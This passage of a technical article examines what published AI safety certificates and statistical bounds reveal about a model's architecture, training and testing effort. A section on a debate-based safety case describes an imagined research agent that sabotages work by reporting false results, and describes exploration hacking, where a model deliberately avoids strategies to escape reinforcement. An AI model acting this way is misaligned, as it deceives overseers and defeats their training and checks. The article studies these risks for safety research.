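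A second method replaces the boxes with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and calculates how much of the mixture's probability lies above a threshold. One threshold balances missed harm against false alarms, and the other is the lowest score of any harmful prompt in a small test set.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Certified coverage | Cautious threshold | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
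| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 0.15 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 0.13 | 100% |

BERT's jump to 100 percent comes with many false alarms. On the test set, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful fell from 93 to 63 percent. The 100 percent figure is also rounded and applies to the fitted distribution. It does not cover every prompt, since a known toxic prompt scored 0.070. None of these certificates covers the encoder, the large part of the model that turns a prompt into a point.

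The regions still reveal facts about the encoder. Kezins and colleagues never give $d$ as a number, but anyone could work it out from a published box, which has two bounds for each dimension. If they used the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768, the box has 1,536 bounds and needs a rotation matrix with 589,824 entries, because they rotated the axes to make the box fit more tightly.

The wording of such a specification can hint at the architecture even without numbers. Kezins and colleagues used the first token's hidden state for encoder models such as BERT, and the last token's for decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, so a phrase like "the representation of the final token" suggests a decoder-only model. The Gaussian's covariance matrix is another hint. A full matrix, which describes how every pair of dimensions varies together, takes many more samples than dimensions to estimate.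 They used full matrices in the final certificates for BERT and GPT-2, but fell back on a diagonal matrix for Llama, which ignores how dimensions vary together. A reader who knew the number of samples could therefore take "diagonal covariance" as a sign of a wide model.

An outsider cannot apply such a specification without the encoder, which is needed to check whether a prompt falls inside the box. The outsider could still test a guess about the model by running the same public collection of toxic prompts through an open model and checking where the points land. Fine-tuning moves the points, so a match would be only rough evidence. A developer who publishes the box but withholds the encoder reveals the dimension and possibly the model family, while users get a guarantee that they cannot apply to any prompt. Kezins and colleagues recommend treating results for individual models as sensitive,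 although they see no way to turn a failing point back into a prompt.

### Proofs about the weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy, over all 16.8 million possible inputs, for each of 151 tiny one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The theorem mentions only inputs and outputs, but its proof combines a general argument, valid for any weights in this architecture, with a calculation on one model's weights that produces the bound. Publishing the argument therefore reveals the architecture, and a reader needs the weights to repeat the calculation.

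The team first worked out how the models solve the task. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most. The proofs differ in how much of this knowledge they use.

| Proof | Internal knowledge it uses | Average accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: it runs the model on every input | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ |
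| Cubic | The separate paths through the model, and which parts matter | 95.31% | about $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | The fuller account of attention and copying | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |

The brute-force proof, which treats the model as a black box, gives the tightest bound. Knowledge of the model's internals makes a proof shorter. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. It shows that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on many related inputs. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the model tend to give tighter bounds.

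Checking every prompt is impossible for a large language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof of a tight guarantee over all of them, if one is possible, would have to use details of the model's internals. Gross and colleagues found that small approximation errors could compound into a useless bound even in their one-layer models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation of a network, since a better explanation yields a tighter bound or a shorter proof. A competitor could likewise take a tight bound from a short proof as evidence that the developer understands the model well. The bound can also reveal something about the weights. For one family of proofs, Gross and colleagues found that the bound rises as a particular matrix gets closer to a single simple pattern. This relationship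 accounts for about 41 percent of the variation between models, so a reader who knows which proof the developer used could make a rough guess about the matrix.

### When the architecture is already known

Architecture is often public or easy to guess. The ACAS Xu properties reveal nothing new about the networks' design, because Katz and colleagues published the design with them. *MUC-G4* (2025) repeats the layer and neuron counts when describing its benchmarks, and MathWorks notes that the yearly verification contest uses the same networks. All three guardrail classifiers start from models whose weights anyone can download. Almost no reader would be surprised to see the word "transformer" in a specification for a commercial chatbot.

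A specification reveals more new information when it describes a part that outsiders cannot query. The known methods for measuring a language model's width depend on scores that its interface exposes, directly or indirectly. A guardrail that only blocks or passes a message exposes far less, so a published box around its hidden states could reveal a width that nobody had measured. If eight widths were equally likely beforehand, learning the width would provide 3 bits of information. The arrangement of several networks is also hard to guess. Few engineers would have expected ACAS Xu to use 45 networks and select among them using the previous advisory and a countdown, though many would have expected the ReLU layers.

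Sometimes a developer can avoid disclosing the architecture by rewording the specification. It could describe the 45 networks as one function with seven inputs, replacing "Tested on $N_{1,9}$" with "if the previous advisory was clear of conflict and 100 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation". The properties would cover the same cases without mentioning an array, though a reader might wonder why only nine values of the time ever appear. It is a separate question whether a guarantee stated only over such an interface is enough, or whether cryptography can hide the architecture along with the weights. Kezins and colleagues could not reword their specification in a comparable way, because the only precise description of their harmful region is its coordinates inside the model.

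## What do the premises of a certified network reveal about how it was trained?

A robustness proof for a large network is evidence about its training, because verifiers can prove very little about most large networks unless the developer trained them to be provable. The cause is the looseness of the verifier's bounds, which already appears in a network with two ReLU units. Together they can compute the distance between two numbers:

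$$|x_1 - x_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Let both inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Each difference is between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and gets [0, 0.4]. The true range is [0, 0.2], because the units are never positive at the same time. This network would meet a specification that required the output to stay below 0.3, but a verifier that used only intervals would return "inconclusive".

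The slack comes from units that can switch between zero and a positive number inside the region. If $x_1$ lies in [1.9, 2.1] instead, one unit is always positive and the other always zero, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.8, 1.2]. Rearranging the units can't always remove the slack. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that, under one way of bounding ReLU units, no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds over the whole unit square.

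The slack compounds from layer to layer in deep networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures it by *tightness*, the width of the best possible range divided by the width of the interval range. Tightness is one half in the example above. The paper shows that, in simplified networks without ReLU units, tightness before training falls exponentially with the number of layers.

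### How training closes the gap

Interval-bound training, usually called IBP after interval bound propagation, puts the verifier's arithmetic inside the training loop. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a measure of error, on each training image. IBP computes ranges for the scores over a whole region around the image, takes the worst scores in those ranges, and lowers the loss on them. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns a box with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ into a box with

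$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. Dropping the signs loses any cancellation between positive and negative contributions, so the box grows. Wide final ranges produce a high loss, and training therefore moves the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow.

Few choices of weights give tight interval bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network without ReLU units, the bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, all the routes between them contribute with the same sign. If a network with ten inputs and ten outputs meets this condition, and none of its 100 combined weights (one for each input-output pair) is zero, at most 19 of their signs can be chosen freely. IBP training pushes real networks most of the way towards this condition, which leaves them less freedom to fit the data.

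In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured this trade-off by training one convolutional network design with each of the main methods. They tuned every method systematically and checked the resulting networks with the same verifier. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, when each pixel value may change by at most 2/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
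|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | not given | not given |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| SABR (small boxes) | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP (mixed loss) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only images for which the verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the answer. At a distance of 8/255, IBP's clean accuracy drops to 48.51 percent.

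Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains on the altered image. The resulting network withstands attacks better than any other in the table, yet the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. The figure "about 0%" comes from ten images, and the verifier settled none of them within 1,000 seconds. Ten images alone would be weak evidence, since a network with a true rate of 20% would produce the same result 11% of the time. But the same thing happened with both adversarial methods in *CTBENCH*, at every distance and on every dataset tested.

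SABR and MTL-IBP borrow from adversarial training to recover some accuracy. SABR first looks for a damaging change, then propagates intervals only through a small box around the altered image. MTL-IBP mixes two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}},$$

with a weight $\tau$ between 0 and 1. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training still have IBP at their core.

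A developer who reports a certified accuracy of 60 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has almost certainly used some form of interval-based training. *Position* (2025) likewise says that certificates that rely on bound propagation require an added term in the training loss. Very small networks are an exception. For example, Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which engineers had trained only to imitate a score table.

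### Traces in the verification results

The verifier's results also help to distinguish the interval-based methods. A small box or a mixed loss does not bound the true worst case, so a low training loss does not prove robustness, and the developer may need a computationally heavy search afterwards. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list two earlier results for MTL-IBP at 2/255, in which a fast, incomplete verifier certified 51.35 percent of images and a complete one certified 63.24 percent. When they retrained a plain IBP network from published settings, the fast verifier alone certified 53.21 percent. Attacks failed on 57.50 percent of the images, so a complete verifier could have added at most about four percentage points.

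A guarantee that includes both figures, or a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, is therefore some evidence that the network was trained with one of the newer methods. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, where the fast verifier does almost as well as the complete one on SABR networks too.

A certificate file can hold similar evidence. If it lists a range for each neuron, as one format described earlier does, a reader can count the neurons that might switch. On handwritten digits at distance 0.1, *CTBENCH* reports about a third as many switching neurons in a network trained with IBP as in one trained with a leading adversarial method. That comparison used sampled inputs, though, and counting from a file would give too high a number if its ranges were loose.

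### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A developer can also build the bound into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ moves its output by at most $Ld$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certificate without a separate verifier. With distances measured by $p=2$, the answer cannot change within

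$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If $L=1$ and the two scores differ by 0.4, the certified radius is about 0.283, just over 72/255. Computing it requires running the network on the image only once. A network with $L=1$ and tiny gaps between its scores would produce correct but useless certificates, so developers add a training loss that widens the gaps.

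The choice of distance is a strong clue to this family. The interval-based methods in *CTBENCH* all use $p=\infty$, whereas most work on Lipschitz-bounded networks reports $p=2$ at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies 73.2, 58.8 and 43.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at these radii, and its clean accuracy is 85.0 percent. Randomized smoothing also commonly uses $p=2$, but its guarantees hold only with a stated confidence.

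These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for IBP. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 moves the image by about 111/255 under $p=2$. A network also tends to be more robust under the distance its developer trained for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that a Lipschitz-bounded network's accuracy falls from 81.6 percent on clean images to 21.0 percent when attackers may change every value by 8/255. The accuracy of an IBP network trained for that threat falls from 48.9 percent to 35.4 percent.

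The radius in a guarantee may suggest a training setting. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for ImageNet, a large image collection, at radii of 36/255 and 1, and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. A reader who recognised their recipe could guess the maximum training radius from the guarantee.

A premise that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs also rules out an ordinary transformer, because standard attention, a transformer's core operation, has no such constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, even with modified attention, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

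| Training method | Premise or result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | High accuracy against named attacks, with little or no certified accuracy |
| IBP | $p=\infty$, low clean accuracy, and almost no gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | $p=\infty$, higher clean accuracy, and at small distances a large benefit from a slow verifier |
| Lipschitz-bounded design | A stated constant $L$, usually $p=2$, and a certificate for any new input after one run |

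### From an accuracy pair to a method

Suppose an unnamed developer reports 79.24 percent clean and 62.84 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. These figures come from the paper that introduced SABR, so we can check an inference about the training method. A reader who does not know the source gives adversarial training, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP a probability of one quarter each.

Bayes' rule also needs the probability of these figures under each method. A simple assumption is that results for method $m$ scatter around the *CTBENCH* figures, $a_m$ for clean and $c_m$ for certified accuracy, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation $s$:

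$$p(a, c \mid m) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a_m)^2 + (c-c_m)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating a training run with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, so we set $s = 0.5$. Adversarial training can be ruled out because its certified accuracy is near zero. IBP is off by 11.75 points on clean accuracy and 6.85 on certified accuracy, so its exponential factor is about $e^{-370}$. SABR is off by 1.38 and 0.77 points, for a factor of $e^{-4.99}$, and MTL-IBP by 0.42 and 1.57, for $e^{-5.28}$. With equal priors, the posterior is 57 percent for SABR and 43 percent for MTL-IBP.

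The reader has ruled out two methods and can barely choose between the others. By the Shannon measure, the pair has revealed about one of the original two bits. Ruling out IBP does not depend much on the choice of $s$, because even the best-tuned IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues list for this setting has a certified accuracy of 55.99 percent, almost seven points too low.

The same calculation can assign a high probability to the wrong training method. Kaulen and colleagues used plain IBP, after searching for better training settings, to produce a network with a clean accuracy of 52.59 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.09 percent at 8/255. In *CTBENCH*, the clean and certified accuracies are 52.71 and 35.34 percent for SABR, 54.28 and 35.41 for MTL-IBP, and 48.51 and 35.28 for IBP. With equal priors on these three methods, the formula gives SABR a probability above 99 percent.

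Their explanation is that each training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy along a curve. A published pair of accuracies is one point on that curve, and depends on how the developers tuned the method. After retuning, the curves for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP lie close together at 8/255. At 2/255, the SABR and MTL-IBP curves overlap, but the plain IBP curve stays well apart from them. A reader should therefore compare a published pair with whole curves, and expect to identify a family of methods more often than a single one.

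Even the curves may be a poor comparison for an outside developer's network. Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues found that this inflates the results. A developer who kept the test images separate would report lower figures, so readers might wrongly infer that the developer had used an older method.

### When the training is itself a premise

In all these cases the reader guesses at how the network was trained, but a certificate that is valid for the finished weights is valid however the developer found them. An oversight theorem, by contrast, states that a training arrangement rewards good behaviour under certain conditions, so its premises have to include the arrangement.

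*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such premises might reveal. Its example is an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent's answers are too hard for people to check directly, so the company trains it through a debate between two models. A "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. A model that imitates human judges settles the final sub-question, and the outcome determines the rewards.

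The safety case has four main claims, each of which depends on further premises: the models have learned to play the game well; good play implies that at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of answers are wrong; further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$; and errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

| Premise | What it discloses |
|---|---|
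| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither player could gain much by changing its policy | The developer used a two-player game, and has some test for when training has gone far enough |
| The players have not avoided strategies that would earn a high reward | The developer considers deliberate underperformance possible, and has looked for it |
| The simulated judge has limited systematic error | A model supplies the reward, and the developer has compared it with human judgement |
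| Small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer | The protocol may be unable to answer some kinds of questions |
| Training continues at a stated interval during deployment | The weights change, and the developer evaluates the system's work |
| Individual mistakes can do only limited damage | Where the system runs, and what it can affect |

The premise about avoided strategies is the least settled. A model might avoid trying a good counterargument to keep training from reinforcing that behaviour, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. They admit that nobody yet has a robust way to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. A guarantee that cited this test would reveal an extra stage of training, and perhaps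 how much computation the developer used for it.

The proof has to specify how training continues, because the agent might behave differently once it is in use. In the sketch, debate evaluates every action, and the developer updates the model after every $k$ steps. If a single bad decision causes a loss of at most $\rho$, the loss between updates is at most about $\rho k$. Suppose a published guarantee caps this loss at 1,000 units and the loss from a single bad decision at 2. A reader can infer that the developer allows about 500 decisions between updates.

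The premise of limited damage reveals the setting in even more detail. Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, after which something like a research paper is taken out and the datacentre is reset. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch, so the table shows what a future guarantee of this kind would probably have to disclose.

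### Restating the training as a property of the result

For a certified network, a developer can often replace a description of the training with a property of the finished weights. For example, instead of saying that the network was trained with orthogonal layers, the developer can say that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for $p=2$. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to aim for this bound. A penalty in the loss can push each layer towards it, a formula can turn unrestricted parameters into weights that always satisfy it, or the optimiser can take only steps that preserve it.

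The accuracy figures would do little to identify the construction. Hu and colleagues compare seven earlier constructions, all trained on CIFAR-10 with extra synthetic images. Their clean accuracies range from 85.4 to 87.2 percent, and their certified accuracies at 36/255 range from 76.4 to 78.3 percent. A reader given only the Lipschitz constant and these figures would recognise a Lipschitz-bounded network but would struggle to tell which construction it used.

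An auditor needs the network's weights to confirm the premise. With them, the auditor can compute the largest factor by which each layer stretches its input and multiply these factors. If the product is at most 1, the premise is true however the developer trained the network. Someone without the weights can refute the premise by finding two inputs whose scores differ by more than the distance between the inputs allows, but can't confirm it by testing more pairs.

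The name of the method would at least tell that outsider what could have gone wrong. A penalty only brings the layers close to the bound. If each of 20 layers exceeds it by 5 percent, the product is $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65, and the provable radius shrinks by the same factor. An optimiser that preserves the bound in theory can also drift in practice. Hu and colleagues approximate a computationally heavy step in their optimiser and correct the accumulated error at the end of each pass through the data. An outsider who knew which method was used would ask for the final layer measurements, but one who read only "at most 1" would have no reason to.

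The guarantee also has to include the value of the Lipschitz constant. Every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has some finite Lipschitz constant, so a developer who wrote only "the network is Lipschitz" would tell readers almost nothing about its robustness.

The debate safety case is much harder to restate. The claim that the system is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases describes only behaviour, but the developer turned to debate because people could not check that claim directly. The system also keeps training, so it has no final weights for the claim to describe.

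A developer could still withhold the protocol's name and say only that it used a game in which good play leads to few errors. Buhl and colleagues expect their argument to work for other debate protocols, so this wording would conceal which one the developer chose. It would also stop a reviewer from checking for known weaknesses. For example, a debater might use one term in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that a false conclusion appears to follow. Some protocols prevent this by letting one debater cross-examine the other, but the protocol in the sketch does not.

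## What do the numbers in a bound reveal about scale and testing effort?

Most numerical bounds are calculated from a formula. A reader who knows the formula can often use the published bound to solve for something the developer did not disclose, such as the number of tests or the size of a dataset.

Testing in which nothing goes wrong is the easiest case. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A developer who wants an error probability of at most $\alpha$ can rule out every $p$ that would make such a clean record less likely than $\alpha$. The resulting upper bound $p_u$, and the same equation solved for $n$, are

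$$p_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_u)}.$$

For "failure rate at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence", $p_u = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so $n$ is 29,956. At 99% confidence, $n$ is 46,050. If each trial were an agent task that cost $2 to run, the 29,956 trials would cost about $60,000.

### Trials with failures

Developers often see some failures, and then they need the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, $p_u$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

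$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_u^{\,i} (1-p_u)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

*From Deferral to Learning* (2025), which applies the bound to chains of language models, proves that $p_u$ is also the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. Most statistical software can compute this quantile. Setting $k=0$ gives the zero-failure formula.

One equation cannot determine both $k$ and $n$, and the choice of inequality adds another unknown. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error measure between 0 and 1, gives the looser bound $p_u = k/n + \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$. Each row of this table supports the same claim of "at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence".

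| Failures | Method | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clopper-Pearson | 29,956 |
| 1 | Clopper-Pearson | about 47,400 |
| 5 | Clopper-Pearson | about 105,100 |
| 0 | Hoeffding | about 150 million |

For independent trials of the whole system, 29,956 is therefore a minimum. Failures, a looser inequality or rounding can only raise the number.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, but acknowledges that the inequality may drastically overestimate the failure rate. The choice of inequality also affects how many language model results can be certified. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied three inequalities to the same experiments at 90 percent confidence. Hoeffding's certified 51 results. Bernstein's, which accounts for variance, certified 72, and a newer method certified 80.

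A two-sided interval reveals more about the number of trials and failures than a single bound does. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports such intervals for the probability that a language model gives a catastrophic answer at some point in a conversation. The conversations are random paths through a graph that links queries with similar meanings. According to an accompanying article with the same title, a second model judges the answers, and the Clopper-Pearson method turns the counts into lower and upper bounds. The lower bound for the worst model reached 70 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 11 catastrophic conversations out of 11 would be enough for that, but so would many larger samples that include some harmless conversations. Knowing both bounds removes most of this ambiguity. For example, an interval from 1.64 to 11.28 percent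 points to 5 failures in 100 trials.

A lower bound of exactly zero means that the testers saw no failures, so a reader could work out the number of samples from the upper bound alone. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which none of the sampled outputs was harmful.

### Checking the method on published counts

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) publishes both the counts and the bounds, so we can check how well the inversion works. It studies rules for when a language model should answer a question and when it should decline. For one rule applied to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, it reports no errors of one type in 41 cases, with a bound of 0.07, and none of another type in 22 cases, with a bound of 0.13.

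Because of rounding, 0.07 could be anything from 0.065 to 0.075. The zero-failure formula then gives between 39 and 44 cases for the first bound, and 21 or 22 for the second. Each range includes the true count for its bound.

That calculation uses $\alpha = 0.05$ because the study bounds two risks at once and allows each half of the overall error probability of 0.10. A reader who used 0.10 would wrongly infer between 30 and 34 cases for the first bound. Another rule made 6 errors in 22 cases, which gives a bound of 0.47. A reader who saw only that bound and assumed no errors would infer about 5 cases.

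The count also depends on which cases the bound covers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses only malicious examples to bound the share of attacks that a guardrail misses, so inverting the bound would give the number of attacks in the test set but not the number of harmless messages.

### When trials are not independent

All these formulas assume independent trials. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 conversations of 30 prompts each, and the model fails either throughout a conversation or not at all. The 30,000 prompts then provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent trials, which support a bound of about 1 in 334 if there are no failures. If the developer ignores the dependence and publishes "1 in 10,000", a reader can recover roughly the right number of prompts but will greatly overestimate the evidence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee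 Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) discusses bounds for AI agents that tolerate some dependence. Each has its own formula, so a reader would need to know which one the developer used.

A developer can also reach a small bound with very few trials by making stronger assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues of whether Gemini 1.0 models could do tasks that might help an AI system spread by itself. Phuong and colleagues divided one task into four milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each. The agent failed all 40 runs, and they reported a 97.5 percent upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Under the zero-failure formula, the same bound would require almost 10,000 complete runs.

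The bound is so low because the method multiplies four small probabilities. The result can be too low if the milestones share a cause. If a hidden condition that holds in one campaign out of 100 makes every attempt succeed, the chance of passing two milestones is 1 in 100, but multiplying the separate chances gives 1 in 10,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that the bound depends heavily on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. Under their assumptions, with the same 40 failures, the chance of completion stays below 1 percent for 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

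### Calibration sets in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model return a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For each of $n$ held-out calibration examples, the developer scores how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. The cutoff is the $m$-th smallest score, where $m$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. For a new input, the model returns every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff.

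A new example's score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions among the calibration scores, provided that the examples come from the same source and no scores tie. The average coverage is therefore $m/(n+1)$, and

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{m}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If a developer states that coverage lies between 0.900 and 0.901, and the range comes from this formula, then $1/(n+1) = 0.001$ and $n = 999$. The upper limit is a general bound, so the actual average coverage can be lower. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact excess over $1-\alpha$, which is zero whenever $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number. With 999 examples this product is 900, so the average coverage is exactly 0.900.

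*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, so an $n$ of 999 would surprise few specialists. The number also doesn't indicate how much training data the developer used.

A guarantee about one particular calibration set also reveals its size, $n$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that actual coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following at worst a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 999$, the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes choosing the size of a calibration set from this distribution, and a reader can use the same calculation to infer the size from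 a stated guarantee. If a developer aims for 90 percent coverage and promises at least 88 percent with 95 percent confidence, the calibration set has roughly 650 examples.

### Noise and sample counts in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has two numbers to recover. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the base classifier would choose most often if Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ were added to the input. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a $p=2$ distance of

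$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by running the base classifier on $n$ noisy copies of the input. In the best case all $n$ copies get the same class. The zero-failure formula then gives $p_A \ge \alpha^{1/n}$. Cohen and colleagues set $p_B = 1-p_A$, which makes the largest radius they can certify

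$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right), \qquad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \Phi(R_{\max}/\sigma)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the limit rises slowly with the number of samples.

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

In published graphs, certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero at this limit. A reader who sees the drop at 0.95 and knows that $\sigma$ is 0.25 can calculate that $n$ is between about 88,000 and 104,000, and would probably guess 100,000, the default in the original experiments. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, the same limit would imply only about 240 copies. But the noise level $\sigma$ usually has to be public because it is part of the definition of the smoothed classifier.

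The number of copies is also a rough measure of computing effort. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so the 500 photographs they certified took about 15 hours.

The noise level is a clue to how the developer trained the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images may do poorly on noisy ones, and the certified accuracy would then be low. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise with the same $\sigma$ to the training images. A respectable certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ is thus some evidence that the developer trained with noise near 0.5. A reader can also guess $\sigma$ from the radius a developer advertises. On ImageNet, the best of their noise levels was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, and 1.00 for a radius of 3.0. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced ordinary accuracy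 from 67 to 44 percent.

### Privacy parameters and the size of the dataset

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence a model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the randomised training procedure. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

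Developers usually set $\delta$ near or below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records in the dataset, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition and expose $N\delta$ records on average. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses $\delta = N^{-1.1}$. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 80,000 examples with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A reader who estimated $N$ as $1/\delta$ would get 100,000.

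Google's language model VaultGemma is a much larger test. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model has 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If $\delta = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences, then $N$ is about 9.1 billion. The published dataset has 13 trillion tokens, which would fill 12.7 billion sequences, so the first estimate is 28 percent too low. Assuming $\delta = N^{-1.1}$ gives an estimate of only 1.1 billion.

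The other training numbers allow a second estimate. At each step, the training method picks each sequence with probability $q$, the expected batch size divided by $N$. It computes an adjustment to the weights from each chosen sequence, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times that limit. More steps or a larger $q$ weaken the guarantee, and more noise strengthens it. Google used numerical accounting software for the exact relationship. When the noise is as small as VaultGemma's and $q$ is tiny, nearly all of $\delta$ comes from the rare chance that a single step gives a sequence away, and an approximation is enough:

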